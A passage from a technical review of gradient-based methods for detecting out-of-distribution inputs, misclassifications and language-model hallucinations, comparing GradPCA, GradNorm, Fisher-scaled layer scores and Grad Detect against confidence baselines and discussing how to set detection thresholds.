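For example, suppose the components span the first two of three dimensions. The centred gradients (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) both have length 5. The first lies entirely within the subspace, so it scores 1. The second has a projection of length 3, so it scores 3/5 = 0.6.

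Seleznova and colleagues prove that if the gradients of in-distribution (ID) inputs exactly span a known subspace, any input whose gradient lies outside it must be out-of-distribution (OOD), provided that the gradient changes continuously around that input. An OOD input's gradient can also lie inside the subspace, so a gradient inside it doesn't prove that the input is ID. If the ID gradients span the whole space, the method can't detect any OOD inputs.

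By default, the method uses only the last layer's weights. The sum of the logits is $\sum_k (w_k \cdot h + b_k)$, so its derivative with respect to each class's weight vector $w_k$ is the feature vector $h$. The full gradient is therefore $C$ identical copies of $h$, one per class. This repetition doesn't affect the ratio, so the default score is the share of the centred feature vector that lies in the subspace of the class-average features.

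The score therefore needs no backward pass, and it doesn't depend on the softmax output, so it isn't just another form of softmax confidence. It also needs far less memory. Storing 1,000 vectors of 2,048 features would take about 8 MB, whereas Seleznova and colleagues estimate up to 7.5 GB for the stored components on ImageNet. Their argument that gradients are harder to imitate than features, because they have many more dimensions, doesn't apply to the default version.

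The next table averages AUROCs over six OOD sets for the CIFAR networks and four for the ImageNet networks. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training features.

| Network | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN | GradPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 86.2% | 78.0% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
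| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 82.1% | 85.5% | 90.7% | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 only | 82.1% | 84.3% | 83.7% | 83.9% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 61.7% | 67.6% | 74.7% | 73.0% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet only | 71.5% | 83.9% | 43.6% | 61.3% | 90.2% |

GradPCA beats confidence by 4 to 20 points. The two other feature-based methods do better than GradPCA on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network but much worse on the ImageNet network without pretraining. DICE, which removes small weights from the last layer before computing energy, reaches 91.7% on the ImageNet network but only 34.7% on the CIFAR-10 network. GradPCA's main strength is therefore that its performance is more consistent across networks.

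However, GradPCA had an advantage in the ImageNet comparison because it used all the training images, while KNN used a sample of 10,000, or about ten per class, and the Mahalanobis method used 50,000.

Using gradients from an earlier block of layers raised the AUROC on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network from 96.0% to 98.0%. These gradients do require backpropagation, and they may contain information that the final features lack. The method still scored below KNN, and a fair test would also compare it with the activations of the same block.

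On an RTX A6000 GPU, GradPCA scored 1,974 images per second with the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, compared with 2,825 for confidence. With the larger ImageNet network, the rates were 103 and 459. Computing the class averages took 10 minutes for CIFAR-100 and 90 minutes for ImageNet with a 50-layer network.

### An earlier way to shrink the gradient

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use the average gradient of each class. Seleznova and colleagues describe the method as projecting an input's gradient directly onto these averages, without computing principal components. This reduces the gradient to one number per class, and a detector can use these numbers in place of the full gradient. Storing the averages for all 25 million parameters of a ResNet-50 and 1,000 classes would take about 100 GB.

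Seleznova and colleagues object that class averages are generally not perpendicular, so the projections count some directions more than once. For example, if the averages are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the gradient (1, 0) has coordinates 1 and 0.8, while (0, 1) has 0 and 0.6. The first gradient looks larger from its coordinates, although both have length 1 and lie entirely in the space the averages span.

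The overlap matters less if the detector uses a Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for it by accounting for correlations between coordinates. A plain norm or a nearest-neighbour distance doesn't make this correction. The main GradPCA comparison doesn't include this method, so the objection is based only on the geometry.

*GROOD* (2025) resembles these methods, but it takes gradients with respect to an artificial prototype rather than the network's weights and biases, so its results are not evidence about parameter gradients.

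### Generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves and needs no labels. Many such models can estimate an image's *likelihood*, the probability density the model assigns to it. Checking for low likelihood often fails to detect unfamiliar images. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assign a higher likelihood to house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues reproduced this problem with Glow, a model that transforms images into simple random noise by reversible steps, and also found it in a diffusion model.

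Likelihood tends to be high for simple images, whatever the training data. It also depends on how a file stores its colours. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and value, each image's likelihood shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. The average likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was only 1.07 bits per dimension in the work that first reported the problem.

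The parameter gradient doesn't have this second weakness. If $T$ converts image $x$ into another format, the log-likelihood becomes

$$\log p_\theta(x) - \log\left|\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The second term doesn't depend on the parameters $\theta$, so it disappears from the gradient. A generative model also doesn't need a pseudo-label, because its loss depends only on the input.

Dauncey and colleagues start from the Fisher-scaled size of this gradient, which statisticians call the *score statistic*. They then approximate $F$ within each layer by a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces the scaled size to the layer's squared L2 norm. Their detector works as follows:

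1. Compute each layer's squared gradient norm for a set of held-out ID images, and take logarithms.
2. Store the mean and variance of these values for each layer.
3. For a new image, measure how far each layer's value lies from its mean, relative to the usual spread.
4. Treat the layers as independent and add up their negative log densities under a normal distribution. A high total means OOD.

Gradient norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, but dividing by each layer's usual spread gives layers with small norms as much influence as those with large ones. A layer three standard deviations from its mean adds 4.5 more to the score than one at its mean. Unusually *small* gradients also count as suspicious, which they would not under a simple threshold on the norm.

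Ignoring the off-diagonal entries of $F$ is a rough approximation. In the layers Dauncey and colleagues examined, diagonal entries were only about five times as large as the others. In a layer with 1,000 parameters, each row has 999 off-diagonal entries. If these were all a fifth of the diagonal and had the same sign, the variance of the gradients would be about 250 times as large in one direction as in any perpendicular direction. Real entries have mixed signs, so the effect is probably smaller, but the approximation is justified mainly because it works in practice.

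They compared the detector with the *typicality test*, which flags an image if its likelihood is either much higher or much lower than usual. They trained a separate Glow model on each of five image collections and tested it on the other four. ImageNet32 contains shrunken ImageNet photographs, CelebA contains faces and GTSRB contains traffic signs. The table shows each method's average AUROC for single images.

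| Training data | Typicality test | Layer gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| CelebA | 84.8% | 98.0% |
| GTSRB | 61.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 72.1% |
| ImageNet32 | 53.7% | 63.4% |

Layer gradients did better in 17 of the 20 pairs, but they worked poorly for the two most varied training sets. For the ImageNet32 model, the AUROC for detecting faces was 30.0%, so the detector usually ranked faces as more familiar than held-out ImageNet32 images. Using five images at a time raised the AUROC to 85.1%, but this helps only if all five come from the same source.

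On the diffusion model, neither method was consistently better. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD set, the typicality test reached 90.1% and layer gradients 55.7%. Both methods used a single denoising step instead of the full likelihood bound, which takes about a minute per image to compute. Dauncey and colleagues did not test other approximations of the score statistic and don't claim to outperform them.

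### More data doesn't make unfamiliar inputs familiar

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues object to using parameter uncertainty for OOD detection. This uncertainty comes from having too little training data, so it shrinks as the training set grows, but inputs can still be OOD however large the set is. A network trained on a billion digits may have almost no uncertainty left about its parameters, yet a capital B would still be OOD because it isn't a digit.

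The factor of $1/N$ in the variance formula shows this. For the gradient (0, 3) in the first example, the variance is 0.009 with 1,000 training examples and 0.000009 with a million. A detector that flags every input whose variance exceeds 0.001 would therefore flag this input with the smaller training set but accept it with the larger one, even though the input is no more familiar.

The objection applies less to the ranking of inputs. For a given network, $1/N$ multiplies every score by the same number, so it can't change the AUROC, and a threshold set on held-out ID inputs scales with it. The remaining factor, the distance $g^\top F^{-1} g$, doesn't have to shrink with more data. A Fisher-scaled score may therefore still detect OOD inputs in a network trained on unlimited data, but parameter uncertainty can't be the reason it works. The same is true of GradPCA's ratio, which compares directions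 and doesn't estimate uncertainty.

The claim that parameter uncertainty disappears has an exception. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it always have a derivative of zero, so no number of such images can determine those weights. The corresponding entries of $F$ are zero, which breaks the assumption behind the $1/N$ formula. If a letter lights up that pixel, its gradient has a component that no training gradient has, and both a Fisher-scaled score and a subspace method that includes the first layer can react strongly. However, they would react in the same way to an ordinary 4 written too close to the corner.

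The distance interpretation can fail when the network does not distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one. For example, training a network to tell digits apart does not require it to learn what separates a B from an 8. If both produce nearly the same activations from some layer onward, their logit gradients with respect to the later layers' weights will also be nearly the same, and rescaling or projecting those gradients cannot separate them.

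## Gradient signals in language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it works like a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary, so a gradient method has to combine a series of predictions into one score. These methods usually try to detect wrong answers, which researchers call *hallucinations* if they are fluent but false. Language models get questions of every kind, and there is rarely a clear line between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

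### From one label to a whole answer

Let $q_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th token of an answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out, so the loss is a sum over the $T$ tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log q_i .$$

The obvious pseudo-label is the model's own answer. If the model always picks the most likely token, each token in the answer is the predicted class at its position, so confident mistakes again produce small gradients.

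The length of the answer also affects the norm. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the $i$-th token's loss, then

$$\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|_2^2 = \sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} g_i \cdot g_j .$$

Suppose the token gradients all have norm 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The norm of their sum is 2 for a four-token answer and 4 for a sixteen-token answer. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.5 and 0.25, so the longer answer now has the lower score. Averaging removes the effect of length only if the gradients all point in the same direction.

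Predictable tokens also lower the average. Suppose a model is unsure whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra. If it answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney" instead of just "Sydney", most of the tokens are nearly certain and have gradients close to zero, so the average is much smaller even though the model is just as unsure of the capital. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, therefore used the number of tokens as a baseline when they compared 46 uncertainty scores. None of the families of scores they describe uses parameter gradients, but gradient norms need to be compared with the same baseline.

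The same answer can also have several correct wordings. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". If a model is equally likely to start with either, the error signal at the first token has an L1 norm of 1, even though both wordings give the same amount and the model assigns no probability to any other. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) raises the same objection to token probabilities. *Semantic entropy* avoids the problem by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and computing the entropy over the groups. The entropy would be zero in this example, but the method requires generating many extra answers.

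Computing the gradient for an answer takes less time than generating the answer, but it needs a lot of memory. A model needs 50 successive steps to write a 50-token answer, but it can process the finished answer in one forward and one backward pass. The gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters fills 14 GB at two bytes per entry, as much as the weights, unless the code reduces each layer's gradient to a few numbers before moving to the next layer. Users who can only reach a model through an API can't compute parameter gradients.

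### A plain norm for the model's own answer

For a whole answer, Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the average token probability and use the squared norm

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \nabla q_i\Big\|_2^2 .$$

The score includes the products of different tokens' gradients because tokens that depend on the same parameters have correlated uncertainties. But if those products are zero and the token gradients are equally large, doubling the length of the answer halves the score.

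Because they use $q_i$ instead of its logarithm, both measures can assign low uncertainty to an answer made up of very uncertain tokens. The aleatoric measure for an answer averages $q_i(1-q_i)$. This quantity is highest at a probability of 50%, so a token with a probability of 5% gets 0.0475, the same as one with 95%. Even the most likely token can have a probability that low when the model has many plausible options. The last-layer gradient of $q_i$ shrinks in much the same way.

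The plain norm measures parameter uncertainty only if that uncertainty is *isotropic*, meaning independent and equally large for every parameter. One argument for assuming this is that the training data of most language models is unavailable, and estimating the Fisher matrix from other text would make topics in that text look too certain. Grünefeld and colleagues tested this by training DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They compared each method's ranking of test posts with the ranking from a matrix based on all the topic groups. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.979 for the plain norm and 0.920 to 0.962 for matrices estimated from one topic group.

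This test favours the plain norm. Each estimate used 200 posts, which can constrain at most 200 directions in the last layer's 15,380-dimensional parameter space. In all other directions, the covariance came from an isotropic prior. The reference matrix pooled the same posts, so the prior determined most of its directions too.

The other argument concerns large networks, whose Fisher matrix has a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. Inverting this matrix requires adding a constant to its diagonal, which makes the inverse close to a multiple of the identity in most directions. But ordinary gradients lie mostly in the few directions with large eigenvalues, where the identity is a poor substitute for the inverse.

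On small problems, Markov chain Monte Carlo can check the norm directly. It draws many sets of parameters that fit the training data, and the spread of their predictions is the uncertainty that the norm should approximate. On six classification problems with two-dimensional inputs, the rank correlation between the norm and this spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Replacing the identity with the inverse Hessian hardly changed the correlation for the three two-class problems, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.97 on a nonlinear regression problem, so the isotropic assumption clearly failed there.

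Grünefeld and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with network size. On one problem, the rank correlation fell from 0.97 with 12 parameters to 0.66 with 17,000, then rose to 0.87 with a million. A second series, with networks of up to 67 million parameters, used a reference method that needs less computation. Its rank correlation stayed at 0.96 or above, but the linear correlation peaked at 0.79 with 266,000 parameters and fell to 0.70 for the largest network. That doesn't fit their description of the trend as "monotonically improving". The second reference method also assumes that parameters are independent, which is part of what the test should check.

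### Where the plain norm fails

The main experiment tested whether the scores could predict wrong answers from four language models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. The questions came from TriviaQA, which is factual, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Another language model judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. *P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

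| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 69% | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 55% | 54% |
| Aleatoric measure | 60% | 60% |
| Squared gradient norm | 52% | 55% |
| Aleatoric measure and gradient norm | 61% | 63% |

The gradient norm alone performs close to chance on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a false claim as firmly as a true one, so its parameter uncertainty can be low even when its answer is wrong. They conclude that parameter uncertainty may be less useful for finding hallucinations than researchers have assumed. Agnimo and colleagues also found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak.

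On TruthfulQA, adding the norm to the aleatoric measure improved the AUROC by 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.4. On TriviaQA the gain was 0.6 points, and the interval included zero. The aleatoric measure needs only token probabilities, so the backward pass contributed only these small gains. Some of the gain may come from answer length, which affects the norm. A logistic regression on the aleatoric measure and the number of tokens would show how much.

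Computing the gradient norm takes no labelled answers, but Grünefeld and colleagues used them to train a logistic regression on each score, with two inputs for the combined score and one for every other. When they trained on three language models and tested on the fourth, the gradient norm's average AUROC was 48% on TruthfulQA and 44% on TriviaQA. Under the rule learned from the other three models, a large norm for Phi-4 indicated a *correct* answer. Dividing by the squared size of the weights didn't fix this. A user would need labelled answers from the model being tested to know whether a large norm is a sign of a wrong answer.

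Quantisation may also have affected the results. Three of the models stored most weights as 4-bit numbers packed into integers, but PyTorch can only compute gradients for floating-point parameters. Unless the experiment converted the weights back to floating point, the gradient norm covered only the unquantised parts, such as the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation layers.

On an H100 GPU, the method took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer, compared with 3 to 7 seconds for P(True) and 5 to 11 seconds for semantic entropy. These times exclude generating the original answer.

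### Training on gradient directions

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, use labelled answers from the start and look at the direction of the gradient instead of its size. They measure direction by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, whatever their lengths. The method works as follows:

1. Let the model answer a set of questions, and label each answer correct, incorrect or "did not answer".
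2. For each question, replace the model's answer with a fixed reply, "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the average loss over the tokens of that reply.
3. In every layer of the network, keep the gradient for one weight matrix, the *down-projection*, which compresses the output of the layer's feed-forward block.
4. On half of the questions, average these gradients for each label and each reply. The averages serve as references.
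5. For every other question, compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and the references, layer by layer.
6. Train a small transformer with four layers to predict the label from these similarities, which it reads as a sequence from the first layer to the last.

The method is close to that of *GradSafe* (2024), which flags unsafe prompts by comparing the gradient of the loss on the reply "Sure" with reference gradients. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that cosine similarity can be misleading because of "directional bias", so it ignores the sign. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) uses two replies, "Sure" and "Sorry".

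Using one fixed reply as the label for every question solves the problems of length and wording, but the gradient then depends only on the question. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish scores for a question from scores for a question and its answer. Grad Detect produces the first kind, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get the same score. Kamat and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most likely token, so each question had only one answer. Their detector learns which questions a model tends to get wrong, and a classifier given only the question's text might learn some of the same patterns.

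### Grad Detect's results

Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models from four families (Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3), with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, SciQ (science exams) and PopQA (facts about obscure people and things). A language model labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with a manual review of 500 answers. The researchers then discarded answers until the classes were the same size.

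The table shows how well each method separated correct from incorrect answers on TriviaQA, the only dataset with reported baselines. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the eleven models.

| Method | Trained on labelled answers | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No | 67.1–73.2% | 73–79% |
| Semantic entropy | No | 68.5–74.5% | 74–81% |
| Last-layer activations | Yes | 64.8–71.3% | 69–77% |
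| Grad Detect, last five layers | Yes | 72.1–76.8% | 80–85% |
| Grad Detect, all layers | Yes | 73.2–77.8% | 81–86% |

The gain of 3 to 8 points over confidence claimed in the abstract holds on this dataset. Within each model, the gain is 4.6 to 7.2 points of accuracy and 7 to 8 points of AUROC. But the stated accuracy gain of 10 to 12 points over semantic entropy is wrong, because the detailed results show 3.2 to 5.8 points. The text also claims that the classifier trained on activations beats every method based on the model's output, but the classifier did worse than plain confidence on all eleven models.

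That classifier is the only baseline trained on labelled answers, and it sees only the last layer, while Grad Detect sees every layer through a larger classifier. The comparison therefore can't show that gradients are better than activations. The two are also closely related. In the final layer, if the fixed reply is a single token, the gradient is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ holds the activations entering the down-projection and $\delta$ is the error signal. The cosine similarity between two such gradients is

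$$\cos(\delta, \delta') \cdot \cos(a, a') ,$$

so part of what the method measures there is how similar the activations are. A fair control would give the same small transformer the cosine similarities between activations in every layer.

Much the same information is available throughout the network, despite a further claim that the last five layers "concentrate" over 97% of the signal. Using only those layers keeps 98 to 99% of the full accuracy, but using only the first five keeps 97%. Since guessing would get half the answers right, accuracy above 50% is a more informative comparison. By this measure, the last five layers keep 95 to 99% and the first five about 91 to 92%. Using only a few layers can therefore save computation, but these results don't locate the source of the errors.

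Kamat and colleagues do not report testing a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on. They take the similar accuracies on the four datasets as evidence that the method generalises, but a detector trained on TriviaQA might fail on PopQA. They also say they divided the answers into a reference half and a training half, but they don't mention a separate test set, so it is unclear how well the accuracies apply to new questions from the same dataset.

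Some of the results are also surprisingly regular. For all eleven models, accuracy is 0.3 or 0.4 points lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so even a test on all of them would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Keeping only the last ten layers lowers accuracy by exactly 0.5 points on every model, and keeping the last twenty lowers it by exactly 0.2. Separately trained classifiers would normally vary more than this, and the results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

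Kamat and colleagues report that the detector predicted whether a model would decline to answer with 94.4 to 99.5% accuracy. This is useful only before the model replies, because afterwards one can read the answer. To compute the loss on "Unfortunately", the method must first compute the probability that the model will begin its reply with that word. Thresholding this probability is an obvious baseline that needs no backward pass, but they report no comparison with it for this task.

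The paper's timings are hard to reconcile. On an A100 GPU, the method takes 92 milliseconds per question with a 3-billion-parameter model, including 45 milliseconds for an ordinary forward pass. But the paper also says that 1,000 questions take two to four hours with a model of that size on the same kind of GPU, or 7 to 14 seconds each. Computing gradients for both replies would explain only a factor of about two. Storing the full gradients might explain the rest.

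### Comparing the two approaches

On TriviaQA, Grad Detect reached an AUROC of 81 to 86%, while the plain gradient norm averaged 52%. These results come from studies that used different models and selected answers differently, so they aren't comparable and don't show that gradient direction is a better signal than size. Semantic entropy, which both studies computed from ten sampled answers, averaged 55% in the experiment by Grünefeld and colleagues but ranged from 74 to 81% in the one by Kamat and colleagues.

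The two methods also differ in more than their use of gradient direction. Grad Detect uses labelled answers to build its references and train its classifier, and it computes gradients for a fixed reply. The plain norm uses the gradient for the model's own answer and needs labels only to choose a threshold and which side of it to flag. Training the same classifier on each layer's gradient norm for the fixed replies would isolate the effect of direction. The plain norm is more practical when there are no labelled answers, but its results so far give little reason to use it instead of the token probabilities.

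*GRADE* (2026) uses another property of the gradient, its *stable rank*, to detect gaps in a model's knowledge. The stable rank is the sum of the gradient matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it measures how many directions the gradient effectively uses. Two equal singular values give a stable rank of 2, while values of 3 and 0 give a stable rank of 1. The gradient of a weight matrix lies in the space that the activations span, so the method computes the ratio between the stable ranks of the gradient and the activations in each layer, then trains a probe on these ratios. The method is motivated by the fact that detectors based on activations alone react to irrelevant changes in the prompt. The ratio also doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, so unlike a norm, it doesn't automatically shrink when the model is confident.

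## Testing the detector against confidence and setting a threshold

Few studies so far can show what the gradients themselves contribute. Some left confidence out of the comparison, and others compared a trained detector with scores that need no training. A fair test runs every method on the same network and the same inputs, and includes a trained detector that uses no gradients.

### A test of what gradients add

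1. Freeze the classifier. For every test input, save the feature vector, the logits and the gradient summaries.
2. Compute four scores that need no backward pass: confidence, entropy, energy, and the feature norm times confidence.
3. Compute the gradient score, and decide in advance whether a large value should count as suspicious.
4. Train a small classifier on the feature norm and the quantities from step 2. If the gradients come from earlier layers, include the size of those layers' activations.
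5. Train the same classifier again with the gradient summaries added, using the same training examples.
6. Measure AUROC and FPR95 separately for misclassified inputs, near OOD inputs and far OOD inputs.

| Comparison | What a gain would show |
|---|---|
| Gradient score against confidence | The score beats the standard baseline |
| Gradient score against feature norm times confidence | It beats a simple product from the forward pass |
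| Classifier without gradients against confidence | Training on labelled examples helps |
| Classifier with gradients against the one without | The gradients add something |

The last comparison tests whether a backward pass is worth the extra computation. For a last-layer norm such as GradNorm, the answer can be derived without an experiment. The logarithm of GradNorm is the sum of the logarithms of the feature norm and the output factor, so adding it to a logistic regression that already has those two logarithms doesn't improve the detector.

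A *paired bootstrap* shows how much of the difference in AUROC between two detectors could be due to the choice of test inputs. You draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and compute both detectors' AUROCs on it and the difference between them. After repeating this 2,000 times, you take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Drawing the good and bad inputs separately keeps the number of each constant.

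Both detectors must get the same draw each time. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 3 points and the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.95 across draws. Their difference then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. With separate draws it would be 4.2 points, too large to distinguish a real gain of 2.5 points from noise.

The bootstrap doesn't cover variation between training runs. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained their CIFAR-10 network three times. GradNorm's AUROC on far OOD images had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across the runs, compared with 0.4 for confidence. The whole test should therefore be repeated on several trained networks.

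### GradNorm on OpenOOD

OpenOOD tests many detectors under the same rules. It tunes any adjustable settings on separate OOD images, whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, OpenOOD sorts datasets into near and far by how hard they are to detect. Each cell gives the AUROC for near images, then for far images.

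| ID dataset | Confidence | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7% | 87.6 / 91.2% | 54.9 / 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8% | 80.9 / 79.8% | 70.1 / 69.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1% | 82.5 / 90.9% | 72.8 / 84.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.0 / 85.2% | 75.9 / 89.5% | 73.0 / 90.3% |

GradNorm does worse than confidence in seven of the eight comparisons, and on CIFAR-10 it is barely better than chance. It does better only on far OOD images for ImageNet, where it beats confidence by 5 points and energy by less than a point. ASH, the activation-pruning method, reaches 95.7% on the same images.

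The ImageNet result agrees with the original GradNorm experiments. Two of their four OOD datasets, one of plants and animals and one of textures, are also in OpenOOD's far group. The original experiments had no equivalent of the near group, where GradNorm trails confidence by 3 points.

The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain, because GradNorm had done well on other networks trained on the same images. GradNorm's output factor may contribute little on this network, which classifies 95% of its test images correctly and is probably very confident about most of them. With ten classes, the output factor is about 1.80 at 99.99% confidence and 1.60 at 90%. An OOD image with 90% confidence gets a higher GradNorm score than a familiar one with 99.99% if its feature norm is 13% larger, although confidence alone would rank the two correctly.

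So the feature norm can dominate the ranking, and it seems to rank inputs poorly on this benchmark's CIFAR-10 network. Park and colleagues rescaled every feature vector to length 1 before computing the softmax, and the AUROC of confidence rose from 89.8% to 92.0%. GradNorm instead multiplies its score by the feature vector's length. Measuring the AUROC of the feature norm alone on the same network would test this explanation.

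Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that GradNorm is also unusual in how little it improves as the content of images gets further from ImageNet's. They used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to sort images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels by how far their content was from anything in ImageNet. The AUROC of confidence rose by 5.6 points per level, while GradNorm's rose by only 1.3. They suggest that GradNorm may depend on low-level image features that CLIP doesn't capture.

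On OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark, however, GradNorm gained 17 points from near to far images and confidence gained 9. Both results can be right because OpenOOD's far sets come from different image collections and its groups reflect difficulty, while Long and colleagues drew all their images from one collection and sorted them by content. GradNorm may react more to differences between collections than to how unfamiliar the objects are.

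### When familiar images look different

OpenOOD's *full-spectrum* test adds corrupted images, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs to the ImageNet test set. It counts them as in-distribution because they still show the same classes of object, as a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Adding them lowers the AUROC of confidence on near OOD images from 76.0% to 60.8%, and GradNorm's from 73.0% to 62.7%, which puts GradNorm slightly ahead. On far OOD images, GradNorm leads by 11 points, with 83.5% compared with 72.3%.

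The result also holds for most other ways of training the network. GradNorm beat confidence on both near and far images with six of the seven training recipes. It lost on both with PixMix, which mixes training photographs with abstract patterns.

However, the classifier correctly classifies only 54% of the ID images in this test. Many of the ID images flagged for low confidence are probably misclassified, and someone looking for errors would want them flagged. The test counts these flags as false alarms because it measures only whether an image belongs to a known class.

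### Results for misclassified inputs

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) concludes that researchers should evaluate error detection on its own, because results on OOD detection or calibration don't reliably predict it. In its tests, softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC above 75% on every medical dataset. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, also found that error detection and OOD detection favour different uncertainty measures. The best measure for deciding which predictions to reject is one that matches the loss used to judge them. A measure of disagreement among several models worked best for OOD detection.

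One benchmark that includes a gradient score in an error-detection test is by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They ran 21 detectors, including GradNorm, on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. For each detector, they measured how well it separates three pairs of groups:

- correct from misclassified ID images
- correct ID images from OOD images
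- misclassified ID images from OOD images

The study plots GradNorm's error-detection results but gives no exact values, so we can't tell exactly how much GradNorm differs from confidence on this task. Its results for other detectors show why the groups need separate scores, because an average over all bad inputs would hide where each detector fails. Confidence separates correct from misclassified images well, but it is much worse at separating OOD images from misclassified ID images, since both have low confidence. GRAM, which uses correlations between activations in many layers, detects OOD images almost as well when the ID images are misclassified, but its AUROC for finding errors is close to 50%.

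### Setting a threshold

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a user still has to choose a threshold for flagging them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and flags 20% of correct predictions. The table shows what happens with 10,000 inputs at two error rates.

| | 5% errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 100 |
| Errors flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Correct predictions flagged | 1,900 | 1,980 |
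| Total flags | 2,350 | 2,070 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 19% | 4% |
| Errors among accepted predictions | 50 of 7,650 | 10 of 7,930 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but when errors are rarer, a reviewer has to check 23 flagged inputs instead of about five to find one error. To keep the share of flagged inputs that are errors at 19% when 1% of predictions are wrong, the detector would have to flag 3.8% of correct predictions while still catching 90% of errors.

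In general, if a share $\pi$ of the predictions is wrong, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the errors and a share $f$ of the correct predictions, the share of flags that are errors is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Whether the flags are worth checking depends on the cost of a check and the cost of a missed error. If each check costs 1 and always corrects the error, and each missed error costs $M$, then using the detector at the 5% error rate costs $2{,}350 + 50M$. Checking nothing costs $500M$, and checking everything costs 10,000. The detector is the cheapest of the three when $M$ is between about 5 and 153. At the 1% error rate, that range is 23 to 793. The best threshold for a particular use is the one with the lowest total cost.

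The threshold has to be set using data that was not used to train or test the detector. To aim for a particular share of errors caught, a user needs labelled errors in this data. With 100 labelled errors, a measured catch rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Without labels, a user can choose the threshold by workload. If reviewers can check 500 of every 10,000 inputs, the threshold is the score exceeded by the most suspicious 5% of recent inputs.

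The usual OOD threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, also produces many false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and FPR95 is 50%, the detector flags 50 OOD inputs and 495 ID ones.

Reviewers should label a random sample of the accepted inputs as well as the flagged ones, because the flagged inputs don't show which errors the detector missed. With the figures in the first column of the table, a sample of 1,000 accepted predictions would contain six or seven errors on average. A much larger number would mean that the detector or the classifier had got worse.

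### Failures and their signs

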